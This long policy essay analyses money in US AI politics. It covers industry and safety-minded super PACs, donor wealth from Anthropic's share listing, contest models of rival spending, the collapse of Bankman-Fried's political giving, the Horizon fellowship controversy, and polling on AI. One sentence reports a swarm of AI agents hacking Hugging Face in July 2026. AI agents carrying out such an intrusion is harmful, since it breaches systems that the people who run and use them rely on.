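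The industry then got a law it wanted. The GENIUS Act created the first federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. It passed the Senate 68 to 30, with support from 18 Democrats, and President Trump signed it in July 2025. Many people concluded that Brown's defeat had frightened Democrats into supporting crypto.

That may be partly true, but the order of events does not prove it. Trump had campaigned as a supporter of crypto, and Republicans controlled both chambers. Legislators from both parties had been negotiating stablecoin rules since 2022. In May 2024, six months before Brown lost, 71 House Democrats voted for a broader crypto bill. Porter had already lost, so fear could have influenced some of those votes, but so could a wish for clear rules.

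It is also unclear whether Fairshake defeated either candidate. Adam Schiff was already leading the California race, and his advertisements drew attention to a Republican, Steve Garvey, who finished second, ahead of Porter. Brown lost Ohio by less than four points, while his party's presidential candidate lost it to Trump by about 11. Even if Brown had won, Republicans would still have taken control of the Senate and its banking committee.

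Fairshake's spending could still deter other politicians if they believed it caused these defeats, even if it didn't. AI companies have a harder time persuading politicians that their money causes defeats. Alex Bores lost after Leading the Future attacked him, but the winner had co-sponsored the same AI law, and other candidates won votes by criticising AI money. A member of Congress might now fear being associated with the AI industry as much as being attacked by it. A threat to spend $500,000 could still frighten a state legislator, whose campaign is cheaper and gets less press coverage.

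### Where money is likely to matter most for AI

Money probably has the most influence over decisions that few voters notice. A senator who votes against an angry public risks losing the next election, and no donor can fully compensate for that. But changing the definition of an AI evaluator on page 40 of a bill carries almost no risk, because few people will hear about it, and those who do may work for the companies it affects.

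The research only partly supports this idea. The meetings experiment involved an obscure bill to ban a chemical, and donors did get better access. But the votes that Babenko and colleagues studied were prominent enough to appear in a national survey, and the shift towards richer voters was largest on taxes and spending, which voters care about. Donors may therefore have some influence over well-known issues too. Obscure decisions rarely appear in surveys, so nobody has made the same comparison for them.

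The ratings below are judgements about AI policy, not measurements.

| Decision | Public attention | What money can pay for | Likely influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build a local data centre | High | Advertising | Small |
| Whether to override all state AI laws | Low at first, then high if opponents publicise it | Lobbying and advertising | Moderate |
| Whether the government may block a model | Moderate | Lobbying and expert advice | Moderate |
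| Which state duties a federal law overrides | Low | Lawyers who can draft the clause | Large |
| Who may test models, and to what standard | Low | Technical experts and meetings | Large |
| How many specialists an agency can hire | Very low | Lobbying on budgets, and fellowships | Large |

Public attention can quickly change a decision, as it did with a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. Large technology companies lobbied for the ban, and House Republicans put it into a budget bill of more than 1,000 pages, which passed the House by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for the bill and later said she had not known the ban was in it. After Republican governors and state attorneys general objected publicly, the Senate voted openly on the ban, and all but one of the senators who voted chose to remove it despite the companies' lobbying.

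The AI safety bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul's changes cut those limits to $1 million and $3 million. A company that failed to change a public vote could still benefit from private talks over the details.

This does not show that donations led to the smaller fines. Hochul wanted the law to resemble California's, and President Trump had just signed an order against state AI laws. The companies' arguments may also have persuaded her without any donations. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know who met the governor's staff, what they asked for and when the bill's text changed.

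Public attention also affected Anthropic's draft federal bill. Within days of the leak, the company promised to revise it, so scrutiny can matter even for a company that has been more willing than its rivals to accept regulation.

Official lobbying reports rarely show what a company asked lawmakers to change. The quarterly federal filings list how much an organisation spent, the issues and bills it worked on, and the chambers or agencies it contacted. Organisations don't have to name the officials they met, say whether they supported a bill, or publish the wording they proposed. A lab's report could therefore show that it lobbied on the FRONTIER Act, but not whether it asked Congress to strengthen the audits or remove them. State reporting rules vary, and many require even less. Researchers can count what AI companies spend on lobbying, but they usually need a leak or a cooperative official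 to trace a clause to the company that wanted it.

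## Can safety-minded donors match industry spending for many years?

Safety-minded donors could afford to match the industry's present election spending for decades. Leading the Future started with a little over $100 million for a two-year election cycle, or about $50 million a year. A fund of $1 billion could pay that for 20 years without earning a return. That is less than 4 per cent of what Anthropic's seven founders would keep at the offer price after honouring their pledge. But the industry could spend far more than it does now, and donors can lose their money or their willingness to give.

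### A model of two sides spending against each other

Economists often analyse such fights with a contest model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. In the model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and each side spends the amount that leaves it best off on average, given the other's spending. Suppose a policy is worth $300 million to the industry and $100 million to safety donors.

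Call the industry's spending x and the safety donors' spending y. On average, the industry gains 300 × x/(x + y) − x, and the safety donors gain 100 × y/(x + y) − y. Each side stops spending when one more dollar would buy exactly a dollar's worth of extra chance:

- For the industry, this happens when 300y/(x + y)² = 1.
- For the safety donors, it happens when 100x/(x + y)² = 1.

Together these give 300y = 100x, so the industry spends three times as much as the safety side. Putting x = 3y into the first equation gives 300y/(16y²) = 1, so y is 18.75 and x is 56.25. The safety side spends a quarter of the total and wins a quarter of the time.

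Suppose public support makes each safety dollar count as three. The safety side's chance becomes 3y/(x + 3y), and the two conditions become 900y/(x + 3y)² = 1 and 300x/(x + 3y)² = 1. Solving them gives y = 25 and x = 75. The industry still spends three times as much, but the safety donors' 25 counts as 75, so the odds are even. The general solution in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives the same numbers if the safety side's cost per unit of influence is a third of the industry's.

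| Situation | Industry spends | Safety donors spend | Safety side's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 56.25 | 18.75 | 25% |
| Each safety dollar counts three times | 75 | 25 | 50% |
| Policy is worth 400 to the industry | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| Policy is worth 150 to safety donors | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33% |

Safety donors therefore don't have to match the industry dollar for dollar if the public is on their side. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) reviews several versions of the model in which a side with more effective spending can make up for having less at stake. Polls suggest that a dollar spent by safety donors could have more effect than an industry dollar, since most voters worry about AI. But nobody has measured how much more, and Alex Bores lost a primary even though Public First spent about $15 million to support him.

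The last two rows show a pattern that Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, proved for this kind of contest. If the favourite's potential gain rises, it spends more and the underdog spends less, but if the underdog's potential gain rises, both spend more. Safety donors are the underdog here, so if they become more determined, they should expect the industry to spend more too.

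### What the model leaves out

These equations don't include wealth, so a donor with $200 million and a donor with $20 billion would spend the same amount if they valued the policy equally. The new AI fortunes change the result only if they allow donations from people who previously couldn't afford to give, or if richer people will pay more for the same law.

Real political spending is also much lower than the model predicts. If a rule cut Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, its shareholders would lose $15 billion at the offer price, yet all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on congressional races. Economists call this gap the Tullock paradox. *Rent dissipation in share contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2020) suggests that people spend a smaller share of a prize's value competing for it when the prize is very large, because each extra dollar matters less to them. Whatever the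 reason, the industry's spending in 2026 is a poor guide to what it could spend against a law that seriously threatened its profits.

The number of competing sides also matters. Suppose two companies each value a policy at 300 but want different versions of it. Díaz-García and colleagues' formula implies that a safety donor who values a third version at 100 should spend nothing, because competition between the companies has made influence too expensive.

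Finally, the model covers a single fight, while Congress can return to AI every two years. With a 25 per cent chance each time, the safety side would have a 68 per cent chance of winning at least once in four Congresses, but only a 0.4 per cent chance of winning all four. The safety side's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether laws stay in place. Laws are usually hard to repeal, which helps whichever side wins first. If the industry won a federal law that overrode state laws, safety donors would have to undo it.

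### Existing funders and a divided industry

Coefficient Giving is the best evidence that donors can support AI safety for many years. It has given more than $8 billion since 2014, although that money also went to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare. Its chief executive, Berger (2026), wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50 per cent more than the year before. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

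Steady charitable funding can build expertise in AI safety. In November 2025, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation it had helped to start. The grant was almost half of what AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional races. When a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that expertise like Redwood's would not exist without philanthropy, and that regulators could later hire the people who have it. But charitable grants can't pay for campaigns, so Coefficient's size is little evidence of whether safety donors can match a super PAC.

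Some people expect the new donors to give quickly. Adam Nash runs Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds and works with Anthropic. He told Pollard that people in AI can already see its effects and are "giving now". Daffy benefits if they do, and money in its accounts can't be donated to a political campaign. Still, the interest of Anthropic's founders in charity began before they were rich. Jared Kaplan recalled that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they discussed which causes could do the most good.

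Divisions within the industry should also help safety donors. Suppose two companies want the same policy and each values it at 150. Either can leave the other to pay, so in the model they spend only 36 between them, compared with 56.25 for a single company that values it at 300. Safety donors then spend 24 and win 40 per cent of the time. Leading the Future reduces this free-riding by pooling its donors' money, but it can't make the donors' employees agree with them. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that donations by OpenAI's staff differed from those of its leaders.

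Safety donors have the same difficulty. An Anthropic engineer who wants stricter rules would benefit from a new law whether or not they helped fund the campaign for it. With thousands of potential donors, many may decide that the founders can afford to fund it.

### Company revenue against private fortunes

Companies can pay for politics out of revenue, while donors use up their savings. A lab with annual revenue of $50 billion would need only 0.1 per cent of it to spend $50 million a year on politics, and the next year's sales would replace the money. A donor who spent the same amount from a $1 billion fund would have $950 million left.

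This difference matters little at present levels of spending, because a $1 billion fund earning 5 per cent could pay out $50 million a year indefinitely. It would matter much more if the industry raised its spending to $500 million per cycle. Matching that would exhaust the same fund in about four years, and matching it permanently would take $5 billion. Anthropic's founders could afford that, but it would be 18 per cent of what they would keep at the offer price, a far larger share than almost any billionaire spends on politics.

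The contrast also exaggerates the difference between the two camps. Leading the Future, too, depends on a few people's willingness to keep giving, since Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans gave it at least $75 million of their own money. And Anthropic has given at least $20 million of company money to Public First's nonprofit, though not for elections.

### Dependence on a few share prices

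Much of the money that safety-minded donors could spend is in the shares of one company, so how long it would last depends on that company's share price. Suppose a political group held 10 million Anthropic shares and planned to spend $50 million a year. At the late-November low of $73.85, the shares would have paid for almost 15 years of spending. At the price on December 3, they would have paid for more than 24. The rise in the share price alone would have added nearly ten years of spending in under two weeks.

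A strict law could also shrink the fund that helped to pass it. If a group with $1 billion of shares won a rule that cut their price by 20 per cent, it would lose $200 million, or four years of spending. That prospect adds to the donors' conflict of interest, and the loss could leave the group short of money just when it had to defend the new law against lawsuits and repeal.

Industry-aligned fortunes would shrink too, but not always as much. Andreessen Horowitz holds stakes in hundreds of startups, some of which might gain from a rule that applied only to the largest labs. A safety donor whose wealth is nearly all Anthropic stock would have few other holdings to offset the loss.

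Safety donors could reduce their dependence on Anthropic's share price by selling their shares and buying other investments. But many of Anthropic's staff can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027, and the last restrictions end late that year. Safety donors will therefore be most exposed to the share price in 2027, when the new Congress starts work on AI.

### Other causes and changes of mind

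AI oversight also competes with other uses for the money. In July 2026, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). According to Pollard, GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing for a surge in donations, and an organisation that studies wild animal welfare has been in touch with Anthropic employees.

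Many donors influenced by effective altruism prefer causes that others neglect. Berger told Smith that Coefficient doesn't spend more on protecting American democracy partly because other problems are more neglected. AI policy could lose donors for the same reason. If a few founders started giving $100 million per cycle to safety-minded groups, a smaller donor might reasonably decide that their money would do more good buying malaria nets.

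Slow giving is another problem. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that spending charitable money well is hard and "not an automatic step". The founders' pledge has no deadline, so they could keep it in full and still give nothing to AI policy before 2030.

Donors' political views also change. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, had made only a few political donations, none to Republican candidates, before he began giving to Republican causes in 2026. Elon Musk promised in spring 2025 to spend less on politics, then gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and mid-October 2026. Donors' stated plans are a weak guide to their spending one election cycle later, let alone five cycles later.

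Safety-minded donors may also split over what to fund. Those who still hold Anthropic shares might fund campaigns for disclosure laws but refuse to fund one for a ban on recursive self-improvement, which Nolan reported some of the company's former allies want.

### Sam Bankman-Fried's political money

A political operation with one big backer can disappear quickly, as Sam Bankman-Fried's did. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's main donors. Protect Our Future, a political committee that could spend unlimited sums, began in January 2022 to elect "champions for pandemic prevention". It had raised $28 million by the end of June, according to FactCheck.org's profile, *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022). Bankman-Fried gave $23 million of that, and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, gave $1 million.

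The committee spent its money only on Democratic primaries for the House. About half went to support Carrick Flynn, a political newcomer running in a new Oregon district who called pandemic prevention his first priority. Willamette Week (2022) reported that the committee's final total for Flynn, $11.4 million, was the most a single committee had ever spent on a candidate in a House primary. Protect Our Future also paid for $846,000 of support through Justice Unites Us, a committee whose stated mission was to support Asian Americans in politics. Flynn is white, and the public did not learn the source of that money until after the primary.

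Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator who led him 41 per cent to 19 in early returns, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). Several of the committee's other candidates won, including Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, whom Public First supported four years later. As with Bores in 2026, the donors spent the most on a candidate who shared their main concern, and he lost.

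FTX collapsed that November. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. According to the Department of Justice, he took billions of dollars from FTX's customers and used some of it for political donations to both parties. Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, and his co-conspirators made more than 300 unlawful donations totaling tens of millions of dollars, either with company money or in other people's names. Prosecutors alleged that one colleague had publicly aligned himself with conservatives and given to Republicans on Bankman-Fried's behalf, and that an internal spreadsheet listed more than $100 million in political donations (Fortune, 2023).

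The charities he funded suffered too. The staff of the Future Fund, FTX's main programme for reducing long-term risks, resigned within days and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some groups had to return money they had already received, because it belonged to FTX's creditors. By 2024, the bankruptcy estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that ran several effective altruist projects, paid back $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Other grantees faced two years of uncertainty, because the deadline for new claims was November 2024.

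### How Anthropic's donors differ

A listed company's shares are much safer for the groups that receive them than Bankman-Fried's money was. Anthropic has to publish audited accounts, and anyone can check the share price. Once donors sell, their cash no longer depends on the company's survival. If Anthropic failed later, its creditors would normally have no claim on money an employee had made by honestly selling shares and then donated.

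Having several donors also helps. Without Bankman-Fried, Protect Our Future would have had $5 million instead of $28 million. A group with ten equal donors loses only a tenth of its budget if one leaves. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder.

But ten donors who all own Anthropic shares are less independent than they look, because if the share price halves, they all become poorer at once. Public First also gets much of its money through a nonprofit that does not name its donors, so outsiders can't tell whether it depends on ten large donors or two.

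So far, none of Anthropic's founders has publicly given close to as much as Bankman-Fried. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported Dario Amodei's gift in July. It was less than a twentieth of what Bankman-Fried gave Protect Our Future in six months. The safety network is therefore less dependent on one person, but most of the expected money has yet to arrive.

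### Republican fears of a new donor class

In November 2026, the New York Post reported Republican fears that Anthropic's listing would create "200 George Soroses". That forecast is far-fetched. George Soros and his son had given $103.7 million to super PACs by late August 2026. Two hundred donors giving that much would give about $20.7 billion, more than twice what everyone raised for the 2026 federal elections. That is also over a fifth of the value, at the offer price, of all the shares owned by Anthropic's staff, excluding the founders.

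More spending by safety-minded donors could make a federal AI oversight law harder to pass. Such a law will need Republican votes in the Senate, and Republicans who believe that AI safety is a cause for Democratic billionaires may oppose a bill regardless of its contents.

Anthropic's prospectus had warned investors about this kind of reaction, mentioning "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The filing did not name President Trump, but Axios thought the subtext was clear and reported that the company had no plans to change its behaviour, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). The risk was more than theoretical because the administration had already put temporary export controls on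 Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models earlier in the year, though companies also list many unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Anthropic and its founders have tried to show that they can work with both parties:

- Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Senator Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee, according to Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*.
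- Anthropic is setting up a "presidential engagement" programme to advise 2028 candidates "in both parties" about AI, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*, reported.
- At least one co-founder will donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Public First also has a Republican arm, and AnthroPAC plans to support both parties.

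Republicans have shown little sign yet of being reassured by any of this. Most of these efforts began before the Post's report, and the sums are small. Brown's gift to the Senate Leadership Fund is less than a thousandth of what Musk gave Republicans in about three months. Republicans may also be suspicious of the timing. Shultz, who is openly critical of Brown, noted that the gifts coincided with Anthropic's attempts to win over the Trump administration. Gifts would be more convincing if they went to Republicans who support AI oversight and continued after Trump leaves office in January 2029.

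### What to watch in 2028 and 2030

By the end of the 2030 elections, public records should show whether money from safety-minded donors is likely to last. The thresholds in the table are judgements.

| What to watch | Sign that the money will last | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Largest donor to each safety-minded network | Gives less than a quarter of the total | Gives more than half |
| Donated shares | Groups sell them quickly and keep several years' budget in safer assets | Budgets rise and fall with one lab's share price |
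| Spending in 2027 and 2029 | Lobbying and staff budgets hold steady between elections | Groups lay off staff after each election |
| A large fall in AI shares | Gifts fall by much less than the shares do | Gifts fall by as much or more |
| A law that hurts the labs' profits | Shareholders pay to defend it | Shareholders stop giving or ask for it to be weakened |
| Party support | Republicans and Democrats both sponsor oversight bills and accept the donors' help | One party campaigns against the donors |
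| The founders' pledge | Large, dated transfers to named organisations | Repeated promises with few transfers |

The two signs about falling shares and costly laws would be the most informative, because they would show what donors do when giving requires a sacrifice. But they may not appear on schedule, because AI shares could keep rising until 2030, or Congress could pass nothing that hurts the labs.

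Some of the evidence will also be hard to get. The annual tax returns of 501(c)(4) groups show their income and assets, but usually appear many months late and omit donors' names. Unless Public First publishes its donor list, outsiders won't be able to check the first row of the table for the nonprofit that supplies much of its money.

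## Would safety-minded money serve the public or entrench a small elite?

If safety-minded donors keep giving for many years, the country could get stricter AI rules that a few hundred rich people had largely chosen. Most Americans want government action to keep AI under human control, which is also these donors' main request. But the donors spend much less on the public's other worries, such as jobs, and some of the groups they fund want data centres that most people oppose. How well their money serves the public therefore depends on the issue.

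### How a few donors could decide which risks count

The argument that safety money entrenches an elite has four steps:

1. A few people supply most of the money. The foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provided most of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.
2. Many of the people involved know one another, so they share assumptions about which dangers are serious.
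3. They pay for researchers, advocates and government fellows, while allied donors fund candidates.
4. Legislators then hear the same concerns from several sources that look independent, and rarely hear about risks the donors ignore.

Good evidence supports the first three steps, much of it from a 2023 Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and $15.5 million that year to the RAND Corporation, a large think tank. Open Philanthropy's head of AI policy sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had once been Dario Amodei's roommate. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded the Georgetown centre. He also joined the trust that elects some of Anthropic's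 directors, but left within months to avoid conflicts of interest.

The fourth step is harder to prove, because people with the same funder can reach the same conclusion independently. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in a conservative student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for slowing AI. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, made a similar charge. Shared funding is a good reason to ask whether groups are independent, but it doesn't show that anyone told them what to say.

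Some of these groups also criticise the donors' friends. Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, a publication whose largest funder is Coefficient Giving, wrote one of the harshest attacks on Anthropic's draft bill. His attack is evidence against the idea that the network exists to protect Anthropic. It is weaker evidence against the claim about which risks count, because he complained that the bill did too little about catastrophes, the danger these funders already care about most.

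### Is popular philanthropy still undemocratic?

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that big philanthropy is a form of power that voters can't remove and taxpayers subsidise. In the earlier example, a gift of $100 million in shares to charity cost the donor as little as $41 million, so the public lost up to $59 million in tax. Reich still thinks foundations can justify their privileges through "discovery", which means paying for slow, risky experiments that companies and elected governments avoid. Early research on AI safety fits that description well, and better than promoting a particular bill does.

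In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings argued that good results do not excuse donors who take over decisions that citizens should make together. On her view, even an excellent AI law could be objectionable if donors had controlled how it was made. Polls showing that the public agreed with the donors would not remove the objection, because people would get their way only as long as the donors shared their opinion.

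In a 2016 article, the political scientist Kristin Goss used the term "policy plutocrats" for rich people who use philanthropy to shape government. The best-known example on the right is the network built by the industrialists Charles and David Koch. Theda Skocpol and Alexander Hertel-Fernandez reported in 2016 that it brought hundreds of wealthy donors to private seminars twice a year and asked each to give at least $100,000 a year. The money supported think tanks, candidates and Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group with about 500 paid staff and directors in 34 states. Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez concluded that the network had pulled Republicans towards positions on taxes and public spending that many of their own voters did not share.

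Like the Koch network, the AI safety network combines research, advocacy, staff training and election spending. But it has no comparable permanent organisation in the states, and it works with both parties, so it has less power to discipline either one. Its main cause is also more popular than the Kochs'. The Koch network is therefore a better guide to what safety donors could build over the next decade than to what they have now.

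### The dispute over the Horizon fellows

Politico's most serious charge was that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A senator who wanted the government to license AI companies had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. All this was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay such salaries.

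Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not work on subjects on which their funder wanted a particular policy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the focus on human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and lost privacy, and that licensing would protect the biggest labs from competitors.

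Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or send them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich labs rather than startups. However, according to a 2022 document, the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular view.

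Fortune (2023) was only partly fair in describing the influence as covert. Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website, but neither Horizon nor Open Philanthropy would say how much of Horizon's current budget came from Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

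Horizon has kept growing. Last summer it had more than 100 current and former fellows and was recruiting its 2027 class, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reported that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. That is a success for a training scheme, but it also means that a donor who pays for a one- or two-year placement may affect who works in government for much longer.

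The later evidence does not suggest that the programme serves one party. By late 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, and some fellows had published essays against heavy AI regulation, according to the Washington Examiner. But the newspaper found other fellows who had worked on limiting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill on chip exports after hosting a fellow. His office did not say whether the fellow helped with it, and Banks may have wanted such a bill anyway.

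Critics' predictions from 2023 have mostly not come true. Congress has not created a licensing system, and the main state laws place their heaviest duties on large labs. Attention to catastrophes did not stop Congress from addressing a present harm in 2025, when it passed the Take It Down Act on the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Stretton's objection does not depend on those predictions, because a funder with policy goals can have a conflict of interest even if it fails to achieve them.

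Other interests now use similar methods. The Bitcoin Policy Institute placed fellows in congressional offices in January 2026, and said in *BPI's Inaugural Cohort of Congressional Fellows* that they would fill gaps in knowledge of digital assets. R Street, a free-market think tank, teaches AI policy through its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*. Banning Horizon alone would leave Congress dependent on experts funded by other donors. If Congress paid for its own specialists, it would need fewer fellows from any of these groups, which Zwetsloot said he wanted.

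The politics of the dispute have changed more than the network's programme. In 2023, many critics were on the left and thought the network helped AI companies. In September 2026, the Trump administration attacked effective altruists for obstructing those companies. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials were casting the movement as the enemy, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric".

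The movement is easy to portray as an elite. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which about 70 per cent leaned left, 69 per cent were men, 75 per cent were white and the average age was 32. Other big donors are unrepresentative too. Babenko and colleagues found that among the top 0.1 per cent of campaign donors, more than 71 per cent were men, 48 per cent had been a chief executive or something similar, and over 12 per cent were billionaires or their close relatives.

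### The case for safety-minded donors

Defenders of safety donors can accept nearly all of this and still say that the country is better off with those donors. AI companies already have lobbyists, revenue and a strong reason to influence each clause of a bill. Millions of people want stricter rules, but each has too little at stake to pay for a campaign. If safety donors withdrew, only one side of the debate would probably be well funded, and ordinary citizens would still have little power.

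Rival elites can also expose each other. Industry allies have publicised the links between Coefficient Giving, Anthropic and safety groups, while safety advocates have publicised how much investors gave Leading the Future. Legislators who hear from both camps learn more about each proposal's weaknesses, and neither camp can easily get a law through Congress unnoticed.

Rival elites check each other only when they disagree. Both camps could accept a federal law that overrides state laws, if it had the right terms, and people in both own shares in companies that need huge data centres. They can fight over who tests a new model while neither spends much on what happens to the workers it replaces. Voters who worry mainly about their jobs or electricity bills may have no rich ally in either camp.

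### What Americans think about AI

Defenders have a stronger case when they say that safety donors support what most people want. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent), thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent thought it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

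More Americans are negative than positive about AI, even when pollsters word the question differently. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published by the research website Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that had chosen participants at random, leaving out polls that anyone could join, and found this result in every one. Pew found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned and 37 per cent took a middle option. Quinnipiac found a narrower gap, with 55 per cent expecting AI to do more harm than good and 34 per cent expecting the reverse.

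Question wording matters much more in polls about human extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll cited by Forlini, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But only 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of extinction in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). These results are compatible, because people can worry about a disaster they consider unlikely. Safety groups that quote only the 73 per cent figure make the public sound more alarmed than it is.

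Donors may have contributed to these opinions, since they have funded warnings about AI for years. But Pew's ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026, and the concern is now common in both parties. Advertising rarely changes minds on that scale. People have also used AI themselves, read about job losses and seen data centres go up nearby. According to Forlini, negative feeling about AI seems to have grown since the administration began attacking those who warn about it.

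Public support for strict rules is less firm than it looks in polls, because people give up nothing by answering. A survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow and heavily regulated development. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. Some supporters might change their minds if a pause took away a product they used or lowered the value of their pension.

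Many people also doubt that the government could control AI. Pew found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly, according to University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one. Safety donors can fairly say that the public wants AI under control, but not that it has chosen them or anyone else to decide how.

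### Whose worries get the money?

Safety donors fund work on some of the public's biggest worries and neglect others. The figures in the table come from the AP-NORC and ABC News polls, and the last column is a judgement based on the grants, laws and campaigns described so far.

| Public worry | How common it is | What safety-minded money does |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | About 80% want human control to be a high priority | Funds research, lobbying and campaigns |
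| Hacking | 73% see a high risk | Funds research on models' dangerous abilities and supports incident reporting |
| Job losses | 65% see a high risk, and about 80% want workers protected | Funds some research but little campaigning |
| Economic inequality | 54% see a high risk | Very little |
| Data centres | About two-thirds oppose new ones | Little opposition, and some support for building |

Democrats and Republicans disagree about some of these worries. According to ABC News, 66 per cent of Democrats see inequality as a high risk, but only 36 per cent of Republicans do. A network that needs votes from both parties therefore has a practical reason to avoid the issue. However, majorities in both parties see job losses as a high risk.

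Jobs do get some attention. GovAI, an AI policy think tank that Coefficient Giving has funded, has studied which American workers could adapt if AI took their jobs, as well as the economics of building data centres. It plans to expand its American policy research team from five people to dozens (GovAI, 2026). Guardrails Alliance campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI rules. But the largest safety network, Public First, has spent its money mainly on candidates who support rules for frontier models.

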